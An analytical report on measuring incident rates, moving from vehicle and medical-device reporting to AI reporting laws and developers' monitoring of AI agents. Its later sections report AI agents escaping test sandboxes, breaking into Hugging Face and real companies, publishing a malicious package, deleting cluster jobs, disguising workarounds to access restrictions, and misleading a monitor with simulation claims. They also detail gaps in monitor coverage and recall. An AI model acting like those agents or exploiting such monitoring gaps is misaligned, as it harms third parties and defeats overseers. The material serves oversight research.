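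This method can be used on companies that don't publish their mileage. It shows which situations their cars handle relatively well, but not whether the cars are safe, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix of crashes.

### How much Waymo's newer miles add

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, according to the company's safety page. That is almost the 275 million miles that RAND calculated are needed to support a claim about deaths, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and unchanging software. Injuries and airbag deployments are far more frequent, so the mileage is more than enough to support claims about them.

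The total also combines cities that each have little evidence of their own. Atlanta accounts for 8.6 million of the miles. In June 2026, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 94% fewer airbag deployments over 5.4 million miles there, both statistically significant. It also reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. This last result is much weaker evidence, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have had no such crash about 30% of the time. To rule out that level of danger at 95% confidence, Waymo would need about 13.5 million miles in Atlanta without such a crash, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have 3.

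These calculations aren't possible for Waymo's former and current competitors. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, but calculating rates would require the companies' mileage. Companies decide whether to publish their mileage, and those with good records have more reason to do so. The published crash rates may therefore make the industry look safer than it is.

### Crashes that Tesla did not hear about

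Waymo owns its cars and monitors them constantly, so it is unlikely to miss a crash of any severity. Level 2 systems are mostly in privately owned cars, and the manufacturer learns of a crash only if the car transmits data or someone reports it. NHTSA points out that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than one without it simply because it learns of more of them.

Tesla's telemetry is better than most, but NHTSA found large gaps in it. In its summary of the Autopilot investigation it closed in April 2024 (EA22-002), the agency concluded that Tesla was unaware of some crashes with Autopilot engaged, including severe ones. A car could notify the company only if it had a mobile connection and the crash hadn't damaged its antenna. The data Tesla received came mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive restraint. In NHTSA's national data for 2021, only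 18% of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment.

The share of required crash reports that Tesla filed is unknown but probably well above 18%. The order requires reports on Level 2 crashes only if they were fairly serious, and serious crashes set off airbags more often than the average police-reported crash. The share is likely to be lowest for crashes in which the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, because these often don't trigger its airbags. The order requires a five-day report on those crashes whether or not anyone was badly hurt.

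The 18% matters most when somebody compares a manufacturer's count with police statistics. Suppose human drivers and cars with driver assistance are equally dangerous, and each group has 1,000 police-reported crashes over the same distance, 180 of which set off an airbag. If the manufacturer counts only its 180 airbag crashes and compares them with all 1,000 human crashes, its cars appear 82% safer. Comparing airbag crashes on both sides removes most of the error. But if one car in ten fails to transmit, the manufacturer counts 162 crashes instead of 180, and its cars still appear 10% safer.

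Even with perfect telemetry, the crash rate of a Level 2 driver-assistance system would depend on the driver's attention and choice of roads as well as on the system itself. People tend to switch the assistance on where driving is easy, and drivers prevent some of the crashes that the system would have caused.

Late reports also distort the data. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Until late reports arrive, the most recent months look safer than they were, which biases any trend that includes them towards apparent improvement.

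NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year from 43 manufacturers, an average of 86 each, with wide variation between them. A reader couldn't tell from the counts alone whether a manufacturer reported many crashes because its software is dangerous or because it has many cars or a reliable mobile connection.

### Adverse events with AI medical devices

Medicine has had mandatory reports for longer, but it has no measure of use comparable to a vehicle's mileage. Manufacturers must tell the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and devices, about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. The FDA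 gives the same warning about this database as about its reports on medicines, and adds that most of the reports are unverified and that there is no information on how often people use each device.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examines the database's reports on roughly 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and many reports lacked information an analyst would need. The paper concludes that the system is insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

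Any average across the reports is misleading because they are concentrated in a few products. If two products supply nine tenths of the reports, a statement such as "most AI device reports concern malfunctions" mainly describes those two products. The database contains no reports on most of the other devices. These devices may be safe or rarely used, or users may not recognize their errors.

That last possibility is a particular problem for AI, because a program's errors can be harder to notice than a broken pump. Suppose a program checks brain scans for strokes, and 2,000 of the scans it checks each year show one. After the hospital buys a new scanner, the program's miss rate rises from 5% to 8%, so it misses 160 strokes a year instead of 100. Each of the 60 additional misses looks like an ordinary difficult scan. The doctor who later finds the stroke has no reason to file a malfunction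 report, and may not know that the program had checked the scan. To notice the change, someone has to compare the program's answers with many patients' eventual diagnoses, which an incident report does not do.

So a duty to report works well for events that people recognise when they happen, but adds little when the harm is an increase in events that would sometimes happen anyway. A slight decline in a chatbot's medical advice after an update would be as hard to detect through incident reports as the missed strokes.

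### What publicity does to the count

The number of reports also depends on whether people have heard about a problem, an effect epidemiologists call stimulated reporting. One of the largest examples involves breathing machines that Philips recalled in June 2021 because foam inside them could break down. According to the FDA, Philips filed 30 reports that it linked to the foam in the ten years to April 2021. By early 2024, the agency had received more than 116,000, including 561 reports of deaths.

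Reports rose in 2021 because some owners realised that an old illness might have come from the foam and others attributed unrelated symptoms to it, not because the machines had become thousands of times more dangerous. The earlier count was far too low, and the later one probably includes many cases that the foam didn't cause. The FDA doesn't treat a report as proof of a cause, so even the 561 are only suspected cases.

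Publicity can make reports rise while incidents fall. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 incidents a month and people report 2% of them. A court case then makes the news, and the share reported rises to 10%. In the same month, the developer halves incidents to 500. Reports still rise from 20 to 50, and a reader would conclude that the chatbot had become two and a half times as dangerous.

News stories prompt people to report old events, so analysts can remove part of the spike by sorting reports by the date of the event instead of the date of the report. This doesn't help with new events, which people also report more readily once they know about the problem. A legal duty to report should dampen the effect of publicity only for incidents that the company finds itself, because it must report those regardless of news coverage. When companies learn of incidents from their customers, as Philips and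 the makers of Level 2 systems often do, publicity changes what they know and therefore what they must report.

### The new duties on AI developers

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that in July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. China's rules mainly require companies to report illegal content to the government. California and New York were still debating bills that have since become law, as SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York.

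The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on credit. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

| Law | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | National authority, within 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | No duty to publish reports |
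| EU, Article 55 | The same kinds of harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" (described below) | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | A yearly report by that office |

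None of the four requires a developer to state its exposure or its coverage, so a regulator who receives three reports won't learn from them whether the model ran a million sessions or a billion, or what share of those sessions anyone checked. A California report must contain the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it happened during the developer's internal use of the model. The last item is useful because outsiders otherwise hear little about internal use.

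Not all of these duties are in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect until those dates. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (Mondaq, April 2026).

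So in October 2026, the EU's duty on the most capable models and California's SB 53 are the ones in force outside China, and both have high thresholds. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
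- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law excludes deception in tests that developers designed to provoke it. An agent deleting a hotel's booking records doesn't meet any of the four descriptions, so if all 150 of the invented fleet's monthly incidents were of that kind, none would count. A model concealing its actions from its developer would count only if someone judged that the deception raised the risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, so two companies with identical incidents could report different numbers.

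If reporting thresholds are high, a regulator can investigate each report properly, and a single verified report would be enough to show that a serious failure is possible. However, there will be too few reports to establish rates or trends.

### Whom the law makes responsible for knowing

All these duties begin when a company learns of an incident. NHTSA requires a carmaker to report what it hears, including new information that arrives later, but doesn't require it to seek further details. The European deadline for high-risk systems runs from the day the provider becomes aware of an incident, and California's runs from the day the developer discovers it.

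A company that looks harder for incidents will therefore report more of them. Suppose two developers run a million sessions each and use equally good classifiers. One examines 80% of its sessions and reports 8 incidents, while the other examines 5% and reports 2. If the examined sessions are typical, the first company's agent causes about 10 detectable incidents per million sessions and the second company's causes about 40, but a regulator who sees only the reports would investigate the first company.

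Developers also differ in how much they can see of their models' use. A developer that runs its model on its own servers and stores the sessions is in a position like Waymo's. A developer that lets customers download the weights has no telemetry and, like a carmaker whose cars can't transmit data, will hear of an incident only if somebody complains. It may therefore file fewer reports than the first developer even if it reports honestly.

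Wei and Heim studied nine other industries and recommend collecting reports from several groups, because each knows about different incidents. They cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. At least ten systems besides the main one contributed reports. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. A similar arrangement for AI might include developers, the cloud companies that host their models, business customers and users. SB 53 partly does this by giving the public a channel to report critical safety incidents.

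More reporters would find more incidents, and the overlap between their reports would help to roughly estimate how many they had all missed. But people who expect a fine have a reason not to report. Wei and Heim argue that a system meant both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible tends to do neither well, and that regulators may need separate systems for each. The FAA, which also has enforcement powers, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation staff.

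Better coverage of incidents still wouldn't provide the measure of use needed to calculate an incident rate. NHTSA can ask a carmaker for its mileage because every car records its miles and a mile is a standard unit. AI developers have no agreed unit of use, so a regulator would have to require the same one from each developer before comparing their rates.

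## Developers' monitoring of live use

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can store many of the transcripts and count the sessions, a measure of use that regulators don't collect. Since people can't read millions of transcripts, developers use other AI models to search them for incidents. They can then divide the number of incidents by the number of sessions to estimate an incident rate, but the count omits incidents that occurred in unlogged sessions, that the monitoring model missed or that a reviewer wrongly dismissed.

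### From a session to a count

Suppose the invented company's coding agent deletes a customer's database. Before the deletion appears in the monthly count, four things have to happen:

1. The company's servers log the session, including the agent's commands and written reasoning.
2. A monitoring model reads the transcript and flags it as suspicious.
3. The monitor grades the flag as severe enough for a person to look at.
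4. A reviewer opens the transcript and confirms the incident.

OpenAI built a system of this kind for the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each full conversation within 30 minutes of its end. It categorizes suspicious cases, rates their severity and passes them to people. Staff don't see the other conversations, which protects employees' privacy but makes it unlikely that anyone will discover what the monitor missed.

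### Sessions that nobody logs

Anthropic had an incident in 2026 that its monitoring could not have detected. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's report of that name, describes an employee whose use of AI was not logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no transcript to confirm this. If the agent had only read files it was not supposed to, probably nobody would have noticed.

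Some business customers require the developer to keep none of their data. The developer can still count their requests, and software can check each one as it arrives, but nobody can recheck the transcripts later with a better monitor. Checking requests one at a time also misses harm that is spread over many of them. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together. This is one reason it is moving towards 30-day data storage for its most capable models.

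Thirty days may still be too short a time to keep transcripts. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript would already have been deleted.

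A company can also store a session without recording whether its classifiers would have flagged it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The setting that stopped the classifiers from blocking contractors' requests also turned off the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so a count of flags on those requests would have been zero whatever the contractors had asked. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, and the search flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety testing. Reviewers found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

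### Flags, grades and reviewers

Most flags are false alarms, so developers filter them before anyone reads a transcript. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes this process for Claude Code, its coding agent. A supervising model flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a third summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or about one for every 500 flags.

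An incident has to pass each of these stages, so the whole system has lower recall than the supervising model alone. In tests with planted incidents, the supervising model found at least 91% of them, but Anthropic did not test the filter that comes after it. If the filter discarded a fifth of the genuine cases, recall would fall from 91% to 73%, and a misleading summary could lower it further.

A monitor can detect an incident and still grade it wrongly. In September 2026, OpenAI investigated an agent that had got past the network restrictions of its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Mediafax reports that OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitor had graded less severely than the company expected. Some alerts had also been misread. When an agent failed to get the information it requested, this was taken as a sign that it had not reached the outside service, although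 its requests had left the isolated environment.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A reviewer may also understand what happened but underestimate how serious it was. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert from two weeks earlier, which responders traced to agents that were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the run.

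Because of these errors, a count of zero in the highest severity category is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since a serious incident may have been graded as moderate.

### What OpenAI's coding-agent figures can support

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK gives these figures:

- The monitor had read tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions from the start of a task to its end.
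- It covered all but a very small share of the traffic, less than 0.1%, mainly from custom or local setups. Coverage was therefore at least 99.9%.
- About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour.
- No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

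The moderate alerts don't give a useful incident rate. "Tens of millions" of trajectories could mean 20 million or 90 million, and the "many" of the 1,000 alerts that didn't come from real use could mean 300 or 900. Real use may therefore have produced anywhere from about 1 to 35 moderate alerts per million trajectories, including false alarms.

The count of zero highest-level incidents is more informative. The rule of three puts the rate of such incidents below 3 in 10 million, taking 10 million trajectories as a cautious minimum and assuming that the monitor catches every case and that the trajectories are independent. That limit applies only to the monitored 99.9% of internal coding use. If nothing is assumed about the remaining 0.1%, every trajectory in it could contain such an incident, so the worst-case limit for all internal coding use is 1 in 1,000, more than three thousand times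 higher.

An assumption about how much worse the unmonitored part could be closes most of this gap:

| Highest rate assumed for the unmonitored 0.1% | Limit for all internal coding use, per 10 million |
|---|---|
| Same limit as the monitored part | 3 |
| 100 times that limit | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 6 |
| 10,000 times | 33 |
| No assumption | about 10,000 |

OpenAI can claim a limit of 3 in 10 million for all internal coding use only if it assumes that unmonitored sessions go wrong no more often than monitored ones. That is doubtful, because an engineer with a custom setup may also have given the agent unusual permissions. But the limit would hardly change even if unmonitored sessions went wrong 100 times as often as monitored ones, because so few sessions are unmonitored. OpenAI could also audit the unmonitored sessions instead of relying on the assumption. If the unmonitored 0.1% of traffic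 is about 10,000 trajectories, and auditors read a random 1,000 of them without finding an incident, the limit for all internal coding use would be 33 in 10 million, with at least 90% confidence.

The monitor's recall is a bigger problem for this claim than the missing 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor misses in real traffic. If the monitor finds only one serious case in ten, the limit for monitored traffic rises from 3 to 30 in 10 million. Recall is probably lowest for scheming, since a scheming agent has a reason to hide what it's doing.

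The monitoring has been useful even without a reliable rate. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the restriction and disguised what it was doing before switching to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them, which made such cases less frequent but did not eliminate them.

### The check against employees' reports

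OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is evidence that the monitor does not regularly miss obvious incidents, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK does not give. If there were 10 reports, the monitor's recall for incidents of that kind could still be as low as 74%, compared with 97% if there were 100.

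More reports would not help with incidents that employees don't notice. Suppose a company's agents cause 200 incidents, 50 blatant and 150 subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and 30 of the subtle ones, while employees notice only the blatant ones and report 25. Like OpenAI's monitor, this one has flagged everything that employees reported, as well as incidents they didn't report. Yet it has flagged only 80 of the 200 incidents, a recall of 40%.

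Employees' observations also don't always reach the people who keep the list of reports, and a monitor can match a shorter list more easily. In May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company began introducing a new process for internal safety reports in September.

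Having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations would be a better check, because it would not depend on what employees happened to notice.

### Coverage of coding and coverage of everything

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a cybersecurity evaluation, where OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. These evaluation runs were almost certainly not part of the 99.9%. OpenAI's incident report says that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had historically focused on internal coding use "rather than research workloads". It adds that the system deployed by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running at the time. The report doesn't state outright that these runs were unmonitored, and "focused" could allow for some coverage of research. But the alert that led OpenAI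 to the incident came from a cybersecurity tool that had detected unusual account activity.

The March figure could therefore be correct without being evidence about the runs that caused the most serious incident. It described one category of internal use, and a reader who took it as OpenAI's coverage of its whole fleet would have been badly misled.

Suppose a developer monitors 99.9% of its 10 million coding sessions and none of its 1 million evaluation runs. Overall coverage is 91%, and the worst-case limit rises from 1 in 1,000 for coding alone to about 1 in 11 for both categories. A plausible difference in their incident rates is enough to make the coding figures misleading. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of its public product. If coding sessions go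 wrong once in a million and evaluation runs do so 100 times as often, there will be 10 incidents in coding and 100 in evaluations, and monitoring could detect at most 10 of the 110.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most capable models, and it aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. Counts from before and after August 2026 are therefore not comparable.

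### Coverage in Anthropic's two risk reports

Anthropic publishes more detail about its coverage, but its two reports of 2026 measure it differently.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use described | Employees' use of Claude Code | Internal traffic, divided by type |
| Share that monitors read | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | From all traffic of one type down to 0.02% of another |
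| Transcripts that people read | About 20 a week | About 50 a week |
| Stated gaps | Employees who opted out, for example to protect user data | Some use of agents, and some employees' use of sensitive clusters |

The February figure of 10% understates how much the monitor reads, because checking an action includes reading the earlier actions in the same session. If each action had an independent 10% chance of being checked, the monitor would have a 99% chance of reading at least part of a 40-action session. The 10% figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 99.9%, which is a share of traffic rather than of actions. The February report also says that Anthropic did not monitor any use of a version of Claude for US national-security customers.

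The August figures vary with the type of traffic. According to the blog post, one monitor checks all output that includes extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. A more thorough monitor, which also processes the instructions the model received, checks 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other traffic in which models use tools.

A monitor that reads a random 0.2% of requests has a 99.8% chance of missing any one incident, and even if there were 346 incidents, it would have about a 50% chance of reading none of them. But a small random sample can support a claim about the incident rate better than near-complete coverage with an unexplained gap. If the monitor reads a random 0.2% of 10 million requests, finds no incidents and misses none in the requests it reads, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 in 10,000 on the rate. The worst-case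 limit for OpenAI's coding agents was higher, at 1 in 1,000, although the monitor read 99.9% of their traffic.

This advantage disappears if some sessions can't enter the sample. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't reach all use of agents and that someone could disable it. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. People also read 50 transcripts each week, but these all come from flagged cases, so they can't be used to find incidents that the monitoring missed.

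Anthropic's monitoring had the same large gap as OpenAI's. On 31 August, the company wrote that its monitoring work had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. He points out that Anthropic found three break-ins by its models only in a later search prompted by OpenAI's disclosures. His objection is strong for evaluations but weaker for everyday coding, where Anthropic's monitors read much more of the traffic. Since the incidents, Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

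### Tens of thousands of cases under review

In mid-September 2026, someone familiar with OpenAI's review estimated that the company had identified about two dozen incidents of unwanted behaviour by its agents. Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, drawing on Guardian reporting, adds that the number kept rising as staff went through the logs. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases.

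A change in the models' behavior over those two weeks can't explain the rise from two dozen to tens of thousands. Mills's figure covers two companies instead of one, comes from unnamed sources, and uses a much broader definition that includes any step outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases come from both tests and real use, and include failed attempts. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

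The figure also has no denominator. Mills's sources say that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 30,000 cases, they would be 6% of 500,000 test runs but only 0.06% of 50 million sessions. The number of cases also depends on how the tests are designed. In one experiment where Claude Opus 5.5 could complete the task only by escaping its isolated test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Running that experiment 200,000 times would produce about 3,000 cases, even if none occurred in ordinary use.

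The figure of tens of thousands is therefore neither an incident rate nor a verified minimum, but if the sources are right, it suggests that the publicly known incidents are a small part of what the companies have found. OpenAI's notices to affected organisations are better evidence for a minimum, because the company has presumably checked each case before telling an outsider. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations and is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which it expects to take months. The number of notices will probably rise during the review even if its agents cause no further incidents.

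Anthropic has not published a comparable total. In August, a US congressman asked how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. Anthropic's monitoring during that year would have allowed it to give only a minimum count.

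## Searches of stored transcripts after an incident

A company that has kept its transcripts can search them for incidents that its monitoring missed. Anthropic did this several times in 2026. Its searches show how much the result depends on which transcripts a company searches and how it filters them.

### Three incidents, then a fourth

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to check whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Staff found three incidents in six runs. In each one, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires a model to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told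 Claude that it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had left a connection open, and Claude got into the systems of real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get further into its owner's infrastructure.
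- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its search and notified the evaluation company and the three victims on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed these cases.

The review was fast but incomplete. According to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September, it relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look for relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and couldn't end the task.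 It then broke into a third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information.

Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with many other evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

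Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began its large transcript scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as the way the company found them. The scan found no fifth incident. The article adds that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale.

### How an incident can escape the search

The July review missed the January incident because the incident's transcript was outside the sampling frame. On 2 September, a week before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, the Office of Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered two questions: which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. That affirmation would have been false because the fourth incident had already happened.

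The larger set of transcripts included many, but not necessarily all, of the non-cyber evaluations, and the categories Anthropic names come from its own testing and training rather than from customers' use. The total of four also excludes Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic plans to assess that attempt separately.

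Within the frame, the first scan discarded about 472 million transcripts. If one in 10 million of these contained an incident, the scan missed 47. Searching for public addresses is a sensible way to find break-ins over the internet, since an agent that contacts a public server will usually leave an address in the transcript, but it's a poor way to find misuse of a company's internal systems. An agent doesn't need a public address to delete other people's jobs on an internal cluster, as one did at Anthropic.

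In the second stage, Claude had to recognise incidents in very long transcripts. The seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company. A model's written reasoning can also mislead reviewers. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

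People misread transcripts as well. The September assessment, which followed weeks of analysis, first said that the internal research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. Anthropic corrected this to one system the next day. The scan also depended on judging severity, because it reported only cases at least as bad as the known four. It might have left out an agent that attacked a stranger's server but failed to get in.

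A search of stored transcripts can't find sessions that nobody stored. Network logs could fill some of these gaps, because they record connections to public addresses even when a transcript is missing or the reasoning in it is misleading. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic had collected such logs for these evaluations and who was responsible for reviewing them.

The victims' systems may hold evidence too. Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the database of the company it attacked, and Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left them. Investigators could try to match each account to one of the four known runs. An account that matched none of them would suggest that a transcript is missing or that another developer's model left the account.

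### What four out of four says about recall

Finding the known incidents again is a test of the scan's recall, but a small one. If the scan had a recall of *r*, it would find all four with probability *r*⁴. Setting this to 5% gives

*r* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

The 95% lower bound on recall is only 47%. To raise that bound to at least 90%, the scan would have to find 29 out of 29 known incidents.

If there were four more incidents, a scan with 47% recall would miss all of them about 8% of the time. If there were five, it would miss them all about 4% of the time. The scan found nothing new, which is therefore compatible with four undiscovered incidents, as many as Anthropic already knew about. Because the recall figure is itself an estimate, confidence in this upper limit of four is about 90%.

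The 47% lower bound is too high, because the calculation assumes the four incidents were independent tests. Anthropic knew about all of them when it designed the scan, and a search for signs of internet access was bound to suit incidents in which models reached the internet. All four happened in exercises from the same company, under prompts that denied internet access, and two of the models had found the same route to the internet. If the four incidents amount to a single independent test, the lower bound falls to 5%. Counting the seven runs separately would raise it to 65%, but four of those runs involved much the same attack on a single company.

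The July review is a fairer test because the fourth incident was found separately. The review had found three of the four known incidents, or 75%, with a lower bound of about 25%. This figure may still overstate the review's recall, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered.

Capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between searches to estimate how many cases they all missed, would not help here. AI models did much of the work in both the searches that found the four incidents and the large scan, so both could have missed the same cases.

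Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would hardly help, because incidents are so rare. If staff read 10,000 and found nothing, there could still be about 140,000 incidents among the 472 million, by the rule of three. Planting artificial incidents would be far more efficient. People who had not designed the scan could write transcripts of different kinds of incident, including some without any public address, and check how many of each kind reached the final stage. Thirty of each kind would be enough to support a recall of at least 90%, if the scan found them all and they resembled real transcripts.

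### Eleven months of contractor conversations

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a search for misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by models. The search covered an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the biological-weapons classifiers on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges there. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with checks too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

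Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that a person had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff sorted them by origin:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately ask for harmful content | 378 | 30, picked at random |
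| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations about potentially dual-use topics, which can serve legitimate research as well as weapons.

The strength of this search is that Anthropic had kept the transcripts and scanned people's messages in all of them, so it didn't have to generalise from a sample. If Sonnet 5 missed nothing and everyone judged the flagged cases correctly, nobody misused the models in those conversations. The table shows how many cases of misuse there could have been without the scan finding any if recall was lower, at 95% confidence and assuming that the scan detects each case independently.

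| Recall of the scan | Cases of misuse that it could have missed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 28 |

Searches are probably least likely to find attackers who spread a project over many innocent-looking questions. A search that covers only users' messages may also miss dangerous answers to ordinary questions.

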